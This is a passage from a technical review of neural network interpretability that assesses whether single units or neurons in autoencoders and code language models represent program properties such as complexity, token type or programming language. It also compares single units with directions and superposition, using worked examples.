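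The low scores may be partly due to luck. Saletta and Ferretti compared every result with the 52% to 54% for random labels, but picking the best unit inflates the score more when the sample is smaller, and they did not report how many methods contained each word. With 600 test methods, the best of 500 useless units should score about 56%, and with 100 methods about 65%. The scores of around 60% for "crypt" and "locate" are therefore hard to interpret without the sample sizes. Shuffling the labels within each word's own sample would have been a better control.

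The sweep also counts only high activations as "yes", so it would miss a unit that is active on simple methods and inactive on complex ones.

### What the autoencoder adds

The autoencoders received only vectors that another network had computed from the code. If one of the 300 numbers in an ast2vec vector could already identify complex methods with 88% accuracy, the autoencoder would have added almost nothing. Saletta and Ferretti did not run the sweep on the input numbers or test an untrained copy of the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's own contribution is unknown. Saletta acknowledges in the thesis that the results depend on both the choice of vectors and the autoencoder.

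The raw vectors contain a lot of information. Saletta trained ordinary classifiers on ast2vec vectors of programs with eight types of security weakness, and the best one identified the correct type more than 96% of the time. The test programs were artificial and often differed in only a few lines, so this was probably easier than classifying real code. The labels also differed from those in the autoencoder study.

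Saletta and Ferretti also did not compare the best unit with a probe on all the autoencoder's units.

Rabin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings*, made this kind of comparison on code2vec vectors, without an autoencoder. After removing duplicate methods, they trained classifiers on all 384 numbers in each vector to recognise ten very common method names, with an F1 score of 99.74% for "hashCode". They also measured how much information each number carries about whether a method is named "equals", and found it spread fairly evenly over the vector. The numbers also repeat a good deal of the same information. A classifier for "main" scored 98.62% with either the most informative quarter of the numbers or all of them, and one for "setUp" lost only 0.3 points with the smaller set.

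If the same is true of "hash", the code2vec input holds the property in a distributed form, and the autoencoder may have concentrated much of it in one unit. That would be a more interesting result than the 91%. Testing each of the 384 inputs would be enough to find out.

### The 91% for "hash"

The highest score in the table, which comes from code2vec vectors, gives the least support for learning without labels. Alon and colleagues trained code2vec to predict names, so its vectors were already arranged by name before the autoencoder was trained on them. For "hash", the best unit from a pipeline that used no labels at any stage was trained on doc2vec vectors and scored 71%.

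Training on names did not help code2vec much with the other words. One reason may be that it learns whole names. Every method called "hashCode" has the same target during training, but "findUser" and "findByName" are separate targets, and nothing in the training indicates that both contain "find".

This suggests that many of the "hash" methods are ordinary hashCode methods. In Java, a hashCode method turns an object into a number that speeds up lookups, and programmers often write nearly identical versions of it. These methods might explain the 91%, but the evidence is mixed.

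This explanation is supported by how common and easy to recognise hashCode is. Rabin and colleagues list it among the ten most frequent names in a much larger collection of Java code. Their classifier recognised it with an F1 of 95.65%, using 33 hand-picked yes-or-no features, one of which is whether a method mentions "hashCode". The explanation also fits the drop from 91% to 79% when Saletta and Ferretti added "crypt", since a unit for cryptography in general should not have lost accuracy.

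*A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* describes removing methods that override an inherited version, because they are repetitive. An ordinary hashCode method overrides an inherited version, so the filter should have removed most of them. But the filter was approximate, and Saletta and Ferretti do not say whether they used the filtered methods. A list of the methods that activated the unit most would probably have settled the question.

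Copied code is a wider problem for tests like these. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, classed 4.7% of the files in this collection as near-duplicates, and expected that the figure might be higher for single functions. The autoencoder never received the labels, so duplicates cannot inflate its scores through memorised answers, as they often do in other models. But ten copies of one method in the test sample count as ten successes or ten failures, so the sample contains less evidence than its size suggests.

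### Ranking units without labels

A sweep with labels can find only units for properties the experimenter thought to test. Saletta and Ferretti therefore also looked for interesting units in the ast2vec autoencoder without choosing a property first.

Their first method was to train 30 autoencoders of the same design on different random samples of the Java methods. They scored each unit by its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in the other 29 networks. Dalvi and colleagues used a similar method on translation networks.

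The technique failed, largely because of silent units. Suppose that two units are each zero on 9,999 Java methods and active on the same remaining one. Their correlation is 1, although they give almost no information about the other methods. Most units scored either 0 or above 0.8, and Saletta and Ferretti attribute the high scores partly to units that are almost never active. The rest scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so most of the active units had no close counterpart in other networks. The unit with 89% accuracy on complexity may therefore exist in only one network. The researchers could have checked this in their 30 networks, but did not report accuracies for them.

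Their second method uses *entropy*, a measure of how varied a signal is. They recorded a unit's activations on 10,000 methods, divided the range from zero to the maximum into 1,000 equal intervals, and counted the activations in each. The entropy is

*H* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(1/*p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that an activation falls in interval *i*. With only eight methods and natural logarithms, three units might look like this.

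| Unit | Methods in each occupied interval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 8 | 0 |
| Active on two methods | 6, 2 | 0.56 |
| Different on every method | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.08 |

For the second unit, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum is 0.216 + 0.347.

The published procedure applies a softmax to the counts instead of dividing each by the total, so each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the count. The second unit's probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02, and its entropy falls to 0.09. With 10,000 methods, a unit that is silent on 6,000 of them would have an entropy of practically zero, however varied its other activations were. Yet Saletta and Ferretti report an entropy of 0.3 for a unit that is silent on most methods, so their description may not match their calculation exactly.

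The units fell into three groups by entropy. Many had an entropy near 0 because they were almost never active. Another large group had high values, up to nearly 6. The researchers considered these "barely useful" for characterising programs because they responded to nearly everything to some degree. The researchers were most interested in a small group with values between about 0.03 and 1, which were inactive on most methods and clearly active on a few. From this group they picked one unit in the 100-unit decoder layer and eight in the 200-unit layer, and looked up the methods that activated them most.

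One of the nine units responded to methods that fetch records from a database. Its top methods all came from Liferay, a web portal framework, and had names such as "findByU_C_T_S" and "getByUuid_PrevAndNext". They belong to classes for bookmarks, journal articles, discussions and other kinds of record, and look like one pattern repeated for each kind. Liferay's code is unusually predictable. In the 2016 study, copying the name of the method with the most similar wording gave an F1 of 59.6% on Liferay, against an average of 40.0% over all the projects. The unit may therefore have learned Liferay's template rather than the general idea of a database search. If Liferay supplied many of the methods with "find" in their names, the same template could also explain some of the high scores for that word. Repeating the test without Liferay would show how much the results depend on that project.

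Saletta and Ferretti could not name anything that another unit's top ten methods had in common, even after reading the code. The methods came from several projects. Judging by the class names, seven of the ten belong to software tests, which may be the pattern they missed. But large projects contain many tests, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people easily find patterns in ten top examples, even for random directions.

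The researchers suspected that single units in the code layer do not encode program features on their own, because their entropy tended to be high. This is plausible for a layer whose 30 units must hold all the information the decoder uses, but none of the nine units they examined closely came from that layer.

### A second study with new methods and labels

In *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain*, Saletta and Ferretti (2023) repeated the experiment with doc2vec and ast2vec. They left out code2vec, so no part of the pipeline was trained with labels. They trained on the same collection as before and tested the units on methods from a different collection, with at least 300 examples in each class.

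They also added two labels based on a method's input and output. One marks methods that both take and return an array (a list of values), as a sorting method might. The other marks any method that returns an array.

| Label | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 81% | 84% |
| "test" in the name | 63% | 71% |
| "daemon" in the name | 70% | 68% |
| Takes and returns an array | 64% | 65% |
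| Returns an array | 59% | 64% |

Scores for complexity fell fairly little on the new test methods, by one point with doc2vec and five with ast2vec. No word scored close to the 87% that "find" and "search" reached in 2021. Because the words differ from those tested in 2021, this only weakly supports the idea that the earlier scores depended on particular projects.

The low scores for arrays are striking because a Java method declares its return type in its first line. Either the vectors lose this information, the autoencoder drops it, or it is spread over many units. Separate probes on the vectors and the units would distinguish between these explanations.

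In the ast2vec network, 39 of the 330 units scored above 80% on complexity. Only one unit did in the doc2vec network, and no other unit there came close to it. The best scores in the two networks differ by just three points, so comparing only the best units would miss a large difference in how many units carry information about complexity.

All 40 of these units had an entropy above 3, so they belong to the group that the researchers had dismissed two years earlier. The researchers now describe high-entropy units as generally the most interesting, although some of them do badly on complexity. The two views can be reconciled. Complexity is a matter of degree, so a unit that tracks it should take many different values. A unit that is active on only a tenth of the complex methods, and on no simple ones, classifies only 55% of a balanced sample correctly. Selecting for low entropy favours units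 for rare and specific patterns, such as Liferay's database methods, and these will always score poorly on a label that covers half of the test sample.

Finally, Saletta and Ferretti asked how well one unit can substitute for another. They sorted the methods by the activation of a reference unit, drew equal samples from the lowest and highest thirds, and recorded a second unit's activations on both. They then used a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the second unit's values tended to be higher for the methods from the top third. This test compares every value in one sample with every value in the other. If the second unit's values are 0, 1 and 2 for the low methods and 1.5, 3 and 4 for the high ones, the high value is larger in eight of the nine pairs. That share, here 0.89, is the area under the curve, the measure Lakretz and colleagues used for their number units.

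The researchers ran the test on every pair of units in the ast2vec network and counted *p* < 0.01 as a pass. Pairs of high-entropy units tended to pass, while pairs with a low-entropy unit tended to fail. The researchers conclude that a unit's entropy is related to how rare its concept is. This pattern is partly a result of the test itself, because a unit that is inactive on nearly every Java method produces mostly ties and can hardly pass. Passing also indicates only weak agreement, since even a slight tendency is statistically significant in a large sample.

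The network's 300 decoder units compute their activations from the same 30 numbers in the code layer, so they cannot all vary independently. This may be why so many of them track complexity. Switching off the 39 units, one at a time and then together, would show whether the autoencoder relies on them to rebuild the vectors of complex methods, but neither study included an ablation.

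## Units in language models trained on code

Saletta and Ferretti's autoencoders received each Java method already converted to a list of numbers, which makes it hard to tell how much they learned about programs. A language model trained on code learns to predict the program text itself, and keeping track of the code's structure helps it do this. For example, an opening quotation mark has to be followed by a closing one, even if it comes hundreds of characters later.

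### Cells for quotation marks and indentation

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel. To find out what single LSTM cells had learned, they coloured test text by the value of one cell at a time and looked for patterns.

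Several cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next line break, so its value indicated the length of the line so far. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if". Another rose with the code's indentation, which marks how deeply a block is nested. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells were interpretable, but that estimate includes only patterns that a person can recognise in coloured text.

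One cell that tracks quotations kept its value for about 230 characters, although the training algorithm traced errors back through only 100. Karpathy and his co-authors suggest that such cells first formed on shorter passages and then also worked on longer ones. Keeping a value that long requires a forget gate very close to 1. If a cell receives no new content, it keeps only 10% of its value after 230 characters with a gate of 0.99, but 79% with a gate of 0.999.

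A short program can work out which characters are inside quotation marks, so a threshold sweep over all the cells would have taken little effort. Karpathy and colleagues reported neither a sweep nor an ablation, so it is unknown how often these cells are wrong or whether other cells duplicate them.

A comparison with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20 showed that the network as a whole uses distant text. In Linux code, a closing brace ends a block that may have begun hundreds of characters earlier. The network predicted closing braces only slightly better than the 20-character model when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The indentation cell may contribute to this advantage, but the network could also spread its record of open braces over many cells.

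### Removing redundant neurons

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, applied the neuron-ranking method of Dalvi and colleagues to five transformers trained on code and two trained on English text, BERT and RoBERTa. The 9,984 "neurons" in each model are the 768 numbers for each token at the input and after each of 12 layers. These numbers belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect one number to represent one concept.

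The researchers trained probes for four tasks: naming the type of each token in Java code, finding defects, recognising pieces of code that do the same thing, and matching code to search queries. They first fine-tuned the models with labels for the last three tasks, so only the token task tests what the models had learned without labels.

They removed neurons in two main ways. The first looks for neurons that behave alike, whatever the task. The distance between two neurons is

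1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between their activations. An algorithm merges the closest neurons into clusters until the average distance between clusters exceeds a chosen limit, and the researchers keep one random neuron from each cluster. Suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with B and −0.8 with C, and B has a correlation of −0.7 with C. A and B merge first, at a distance of 0.1. C is at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from them, or 0.25 on average, so it joins them if the limit is 0.3 but not if it is 0.2.

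The second method, which depends on the task, ranks neurons by their weights in a probe and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The researchers also tried dropping the upper layers, and then combined all three steps. These are the results for token types.

| Model | Probe on all 9,984 neurons | Probe on the small set | Size of the small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 88.6% | 90.1% | 299 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.4% | 89.3% | 599 |
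| UniXcoder | 84.0% | 92.8% | 599 |
| CodeGPT-Java | 85.4% | 87.1% | 299 |
| CodeGPT-Python | 80.3% | 87.8% | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 85.9% | 85.6% | 299 |
| BERT | 74.6% | 78.3% | 299 |

The small sets often do better, probably because the full probe overfits. It has almost 60,000 weights and only 12,000 training tokens.

Across the four tasks, the combined method removed 94% to 99.9% of the neurons with little or no loss of accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95% are redundant. On the token task, clustering alone removed 29% of CodeBERT's neurons and none of GraphCodeBERT's, so most of the redundant neurons are not copies of others. They are redundant only in the sense that a probe for this task can do without them.

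The finding that 299 neurons are sufficient is also weak evidence that the information is localised, because the other 9,685 may hold the same information, as happened with the sentiment unit. Sharma and colleagues found many different subsets that did about as well as the full set, which suggests that the information is widely duplicated. They removed neurons from the probe's input, not from the running model, so the results do not show that the model could work without them.

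For code search, probes on all the neurons scored between 46.5% and 54.1%. The task has two possible answers, so always giving the more common one is right at least half the time. Since the probes did little or no better than that, keeping their score with 5% of the neurons doesn't show where a model stores information about code search.

### Memorised tokens and selectivity

Code is much more repetitive than ordinary text, and many of its tokens always have the same type. A probe can label every "=" correctly by memorising one example. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the probe's selectivity, with a control task that assigns a random type to each distinct token.

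| CodeBERT probe | Real types | Random types | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Java tokens | 99% | 77% | 22 points |
| Filtered tokens | 86% | 15% | 71 points |

The probe scored almost perfectly in the first row, but it could also learn most of the arbitrary labels. When the researchers removed tokens such as "=" and brackets and kept only six types (identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, data types and numbers), accuracy on the arbitrary labels fell to about 17%, the rate expected from guessing.

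High selectivity rules out a memorised list, but a probe may still be able to read the type from the token itself. A probe that has learned from "79" and "118" can recognise "104" if the model's input embeddings for these tokens are similar. This seems to have happened in UniXcoder, where a probe on only the 768 embedding values, before any attention layer has added context, scored 94.5%, compared with 84.0% for all the neurons. RoBERTa, which was not trained on code, also came within three points of CodeBERT. Much of what these probes detect is probably the form of a word rather than its role in a program.

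### "Number" and "string" neurons

Sharma and colleagues also examined the highest-ranked neurons individually. Their clearest example was neuron 519 in layer 5 of CodeGPT-Python, whose five most activating tokens were all numbers (79, 104, 78, 118 and 99). In CodeBERT, neuron 717 in layer 7 responded mainly to strings but also to a parenthesis. Neuron 305 in layer 5 of CodeGPT-Java responded to "identity", "break", "interval", "unit" and "class". The researchers suggest that this mixture of keywords and identifiers might represent text in general.

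They give no accuracy for any of these neurons. Five top tokens are weak evidence of what a neuron detects, especially for individual values in a layer's output, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found equally convincing patterns along random directions. The filtered test set has 2,040 labelled tokens, enough to try a range of thresholds and count how many numbers the "number neuron" misses at each.

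Neuron 47 in CodeBERT's input layer has positive activations on numbers and negative activations on identifiers. Sharma and colleagues describe it as a neuron with several meanings. It could also represent a single contrast, as the sentiment unit does.

### Neurons for one programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, ablated neurons in two running models and measured whether the models could still write working programs. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which specialises in code. They tested both on HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 programming problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. A model solved a problem if at least one of three attempts passed all the unit tests, which run the program and check its output.

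Yin and colleagues first tried an existing method that selects neurons by entropy. For each neuron, the method takes the share of each language's tokens that activate it, rescales these shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy. Low entropy marks a neuron as specific to some language. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Python tokens and 2.5% of tokens in each of the other four languages. The rescaled shares are 0.8 for Python and 0.05 for each of the others, with an entropy of 0.78. A neuron that is equally active in all five languages has an entropy of 1.61.

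The method worked badly. Ablating Llama's 2,752 "Python" neurons lowered its success rate from 46.3% to 42.8% on Python, but from 40.9% to 26.0% on JavaScript. Ablating the "Java" neurons slightly improved its performance on Java. The researchers attribute these results to constructs that the languages share, such as "for" and "while". Another likely reason is that a neuron can be active almost only on one language without the model depending on it, as with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model.

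Their own score therefore includes an estimate of each neuron's effect. For each language, it is the average over code samples of

|activation| × |gradient|,

where the gradient is the rate at which the prediction error changes as the activation changes. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, setting it to zero should change the error by roughly 0.6. The estimate is exact only for small changes, and because of the absolute values it also counts neurons that make predictions worse. A neuron belongs to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other language. The researchers ranked these neurons by score and kept the top 1%.

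These are the results for Llama, with an equal number of random neurons for comparison.

| Neurons removed | Number | Success in that language before | After | After removing random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

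With 164 problems, sampling error is about four points, so the losses are much too large to be due to chance. The Go result is the most convincing. Removing 315 neurons out of more than a million nearly eliminated working Go programs, while success on Java did not change and success on Python fell by two points. In Qwen, removing 6,110 Go neurons lowered success on Go from 71.3% to 4.3%, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 58.0%.

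Other sets of neurons were less specific. Removing Llama's Python neurons lowered its JavaScript score to 9.2%, almost as far as its Python score. Removing Qwen's Python neurons hardly affected its JavaScript score, but it lowered the Python score only from 76.8% to 43.9%, and removing random neurons lowered that score to 54.9%.

The size of each set does not measure how many neurons a language needs. Llama has more than 14 times as many Python neurons as Go neurons by this method, which Yin and colleagues attribute to Python code producing stronger activations. The unit tests also cannot distinguish a model that can no longer solve problems in Go from one that solves them but makes a syntax error in every program. Syntax errors seem more likely, since the model solved the same problems in other languages about as often as before.

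### The neurons that all languages share

Ablating the neurons that scored high in every language, 12,087 neurons or 0.88% of Llama's total, reduced success to zero in all five languages. Ablating the 1.04% that the entropy method had classed as shared had the same effect, as did ablating 0.59% of the neurons in Qwen. Yin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the shared neurons encode universal programming constructs.

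The random comparison weakens this conclusion. Removing 12,087 random neurons from Llama eliminated 54% to 77% of the original success, leaving success rates of only 8% to 21%. The selected neurons clearly matter more, but removing almost any set of that size would have caused most of the fall to zero. Yin and colleagues report only one figure for each random comparison, so it is also unclear how much the results vary between random sets.

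A more basic problem is that they tested the damaged model only on code. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are among a model's most active on any task. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a question in Chinese, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the model on all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting just 30 of these neurons to zero destroyed every ability they tested.

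| Llama-3.1-8B | Intact | 30 selected neurons removed | 30 random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 62.7% | 0% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 45.0% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics in several languages | 69.6% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Code | 48.2% | 0% | 47.8% |

The general-knowledge questions have four answer choices each, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A score of zero suggests that the damaged model no longer produced a readable answer. Its perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better, rose from 9.7 to 1,939.

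Ji and colleagues selected neurons for high activation across tasks, and Yin and colleagues selected theirs for high scores across programming languages. The shared set could easily include some neurons that the model needs to write anything. Removing those would stop the model from writing code, even though they are not specific to code. To show that the shared neurons are specific to programming, an experimenter would have to remove them and find that the model can still answer questions in English.

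Replacing the neurons' activations with an average instead of zero, a common way to avoid excessive damage, may not help. Ji and colleagues tried this on the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and every score was still zero.

### The same word in different roles

A token's type and language are visible in the text, but the role of a word depends on the code around it. The word "for" can start a loop in Python, build a list inside brackets, or appear in a comment. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) presents a test that separates the role from the word. The test covers 188 Python constructs and all 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code.

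For each construct, Wilam generated one set of prompts in which a word such as "for" marks the construct, and another in which the same word appears in a string, in a comment, as part of a name or in another role. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the spread of its activations on ordinary code. If a neuron averages 3 on "for" loops and 1 on other uses of "for", and the spread is 0.5, it scores 4. Wilam called the highest-scoring 5% of neurons the construct's carriers.

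Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their neurons. The carriers for "for" in loops and in list comprehensions shared about 25%, while the carriers found with two independently generated sets of prompts for the same loop shared 87%. The neurons therefore respond to the role of "for" as well as to the word. But the carriers for unindented and indented loops shared only 49%, although "for" has the same role in both, perhaps because the model receives the indented "for" as a different token.

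Wilam then removed the carriers of 16 constructs and measured the model's predictions at points where the grammar determines the next token. The probability of the correct token was typically a third lower than the average after removing 200 random sets. The effect was largest for "try", where the correct token became nearly 400 times less probable.

This is good evidence that the carriers matter, but it comes from a set of 7,373 neurons rather than a single unit. Wilam fixed the size of the set in advance, so the experiment does not show how few neurons would be enough. The carriers were in all 24 layers, and many belonged to the sets for several constructs.

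### What the program does

All of these labels describe how code is written.

| Study | Label | What is needed to assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues | Inside quotation marks, line length, indentation | Counting characters |
| Sharma and colleagues | Token type | Splitting the code into tokens |
| Yin and colleagues | Programming language | The file's extension |
| Wilam | Role of a word | Parsing the code |

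The complexity score in Saletta and Ferretti's study of Java methods can also be computed by parsing alone, and their method names are at best a hint of what the methods do. Three short Python functions show how much a label for behaviour would differ.

```python
def a(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t += x
    return t

def b(xs):
    return sum(xs)

def c(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
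        t -= x
    return t
```

Functions *a* and *b* both add up a list of numbers. Function *c* differs from *a* by one symbol in the body but returns the negative of the sum. A unit for loops would group *a* with *c*, while a unit for addition over a list should group *a* with *b*.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar test on whole layers rather than single units. They averaged a layer's activations over each piece of code and classed two pieces as equivalent if the averages pointed in nearly the same direction. In Llama, this worked best in layer 9 of 32, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 when they asked the model directly whether the two pieces did the same thing. A probe for the grammatical category of each token did worst in the same layer. The middle layers therefore seem to represent some of what a program does, but because the comparison uses every unit in the layer, it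 does not show whether a few would be enough.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines whether a model represents the correctness of code, another property that depends on behaviour. It argues that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things, so it searches the features of sparse autoencoders instead. These autoencoders have eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions.

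HumanEval-X would also allow a direct test of single neurons, because it contains solutions to the same problems in five languages. An experimenter could choose the neuron that best separates sorting functions from other functions in Python, fix its threshold, and score it on Java and Go. Renaming the functions and variables would test whether the neuron only recognises words such as "sort". Yin and colleagues renamed variables, but not functions, in one of their tests on whole layers.

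## Single units compared with groups and with other directions

A threshold sweep tests a layer only along its axes, the directions in which one unit's activation changes and the others stay fixed. A layer also has infinitely many other directions, and the next layer can use any of them as easily as a single unit. A low score for the best unit may therefore mean that the network does not represent the property, or only that no single unit represents it well.

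### The same information at 45 degrees

Suppose a layer of two units holds two facts about an image: whether it shows a cat (1 for yes, −1 for no) and how bright it is (−3, −1, 1 or 3). In layer P, each fact has its own unit. In layer Q, both facts lie at 45 degrees to the axes, so unit 1 holds cat minus brightness and unit 2 holds cat plus brightness. (An exact rotation also divides both values by √2, which makes no difference to a threshold.)

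| Image | Cat? | P, unit 1 | P, unit 2 | Q, unit 1 | Q, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | no | −1 | −3 | 2 | −4 |
| 6 | no | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | no | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | no | −1 | 3 | −4 | 2 |

In layer P, a threshold of 0 on unit 1 classifies all eight images correctly. In layer Q, the best threshold on either unit classifies only five of the eight correctly (62.5%). But a probe that adds Q's two units outputs 2 for every cat image and −2 for all the others, so Q contains the same amount of information about cats as P does.

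Testing single units works less well when a direction draws on more units. Suppose the averages for cat images and other images lie three standard deviations on either side of a cut-off along one direction, with equal random variation in all directions. A probe along that direction classifies 99.9% of images correctly. If the direction draws equally on 100 units, each unit has a tenth of the separation, and a threshold on one unit classifies only 62% correctly. The best of 1,000 uninformative units would score almost as high by luck on 200 test items.

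### When the axes are special

The design of a layer determines whether there is reason to expect concepts to line up with units. A transformer's residual stream gives no such reason, because a rotated version would work just as well. A layer that applies ReLU to each unit does give one, because rotating the sums before ReLU and rotating back afterward changes what the layer computes. For example, if two units have the sums 2 and −1, ReLU turns them into 2 and 0. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives 2.12 and 0.71, which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives 2 and −1.

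*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the axes of such a layer a *privileged basis*. Convolutional units and feed-forward neurons in transformers have one, while word embeddings do not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units are no more meaningful than random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. They took images not used in training and collected those that most activated a given unit, then did the same for random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs.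 They concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

Both networks had learned from labels. The study also included the network that Le and colleagues trained on unlabelled video frames, but only in a separate experiment on tiny image changes that cause errors. The researchers judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed with BERT that looking only at the highest-activating examples can easily mislead researchers.

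Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a score. They randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, in a version trained to label scenes, and counted how many concepts matched the outline of at least one unit's activation. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. New upper layers trained on the rotated activations reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for those trained on the original activations, so the rotation had lost no information. Some rotated directions still had convincing top images, of heads for example, but matched heads less well over the whole dataset, which probably explains what Szegedy and colleagues saw.

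The reply has limits too. This network also learned from labels. The experiment compared units only with random directions, so a direction chosen for a particular concept could still match that concept better than any single unit.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether selective units matter to the network. They measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

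selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and *μ*₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

They tested three networks, all trained with labels: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and measured the damage on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though most of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others.

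Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and cited work on the face and sentiment units as examples. But those units came from networks that had no classes to learn. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that their result might not hold for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that single units hardly affect overall accuracy, then looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so this kind of damage barely shows in overall accuracy.

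In the same layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes can exaggerate a unit's effect, but removing random directions from the layer caused smaller worst-case losses. Removing selective units also tended to cause the largest losses in a single class. Removing the five units most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

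Ablation can show what a finished network relies on, but *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need selective units, and that in some cases selectivity made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

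### More features than units

Superposition gives a more basic reason why single units may be the wrong thing to test. Elhage and colleagues studied it in tiny networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list *x* of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and rebuilds it:

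*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by how important each feature is.

Two features can share one number if the weights are 1 and −1, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The network rebuilds the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). An input of (0.8, 0) gives *h* = 0.8 and is rebuilt exactly, because ReLU turns the second value from −0.8 into 0. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives *h* = 0.3 and is rebuilt as (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong. If both features are present on every input, the network does better to store only one. Sharing adds very little error if each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, because they then occur together on only one input in 400.

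This hidden layer has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version that applies ReLU to *h* and has ten features and five neurons. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the smallest error.

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
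| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature has a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fit in the last row. In the middle rows, the most important features get neurons of their own, so neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can exist in the same network.

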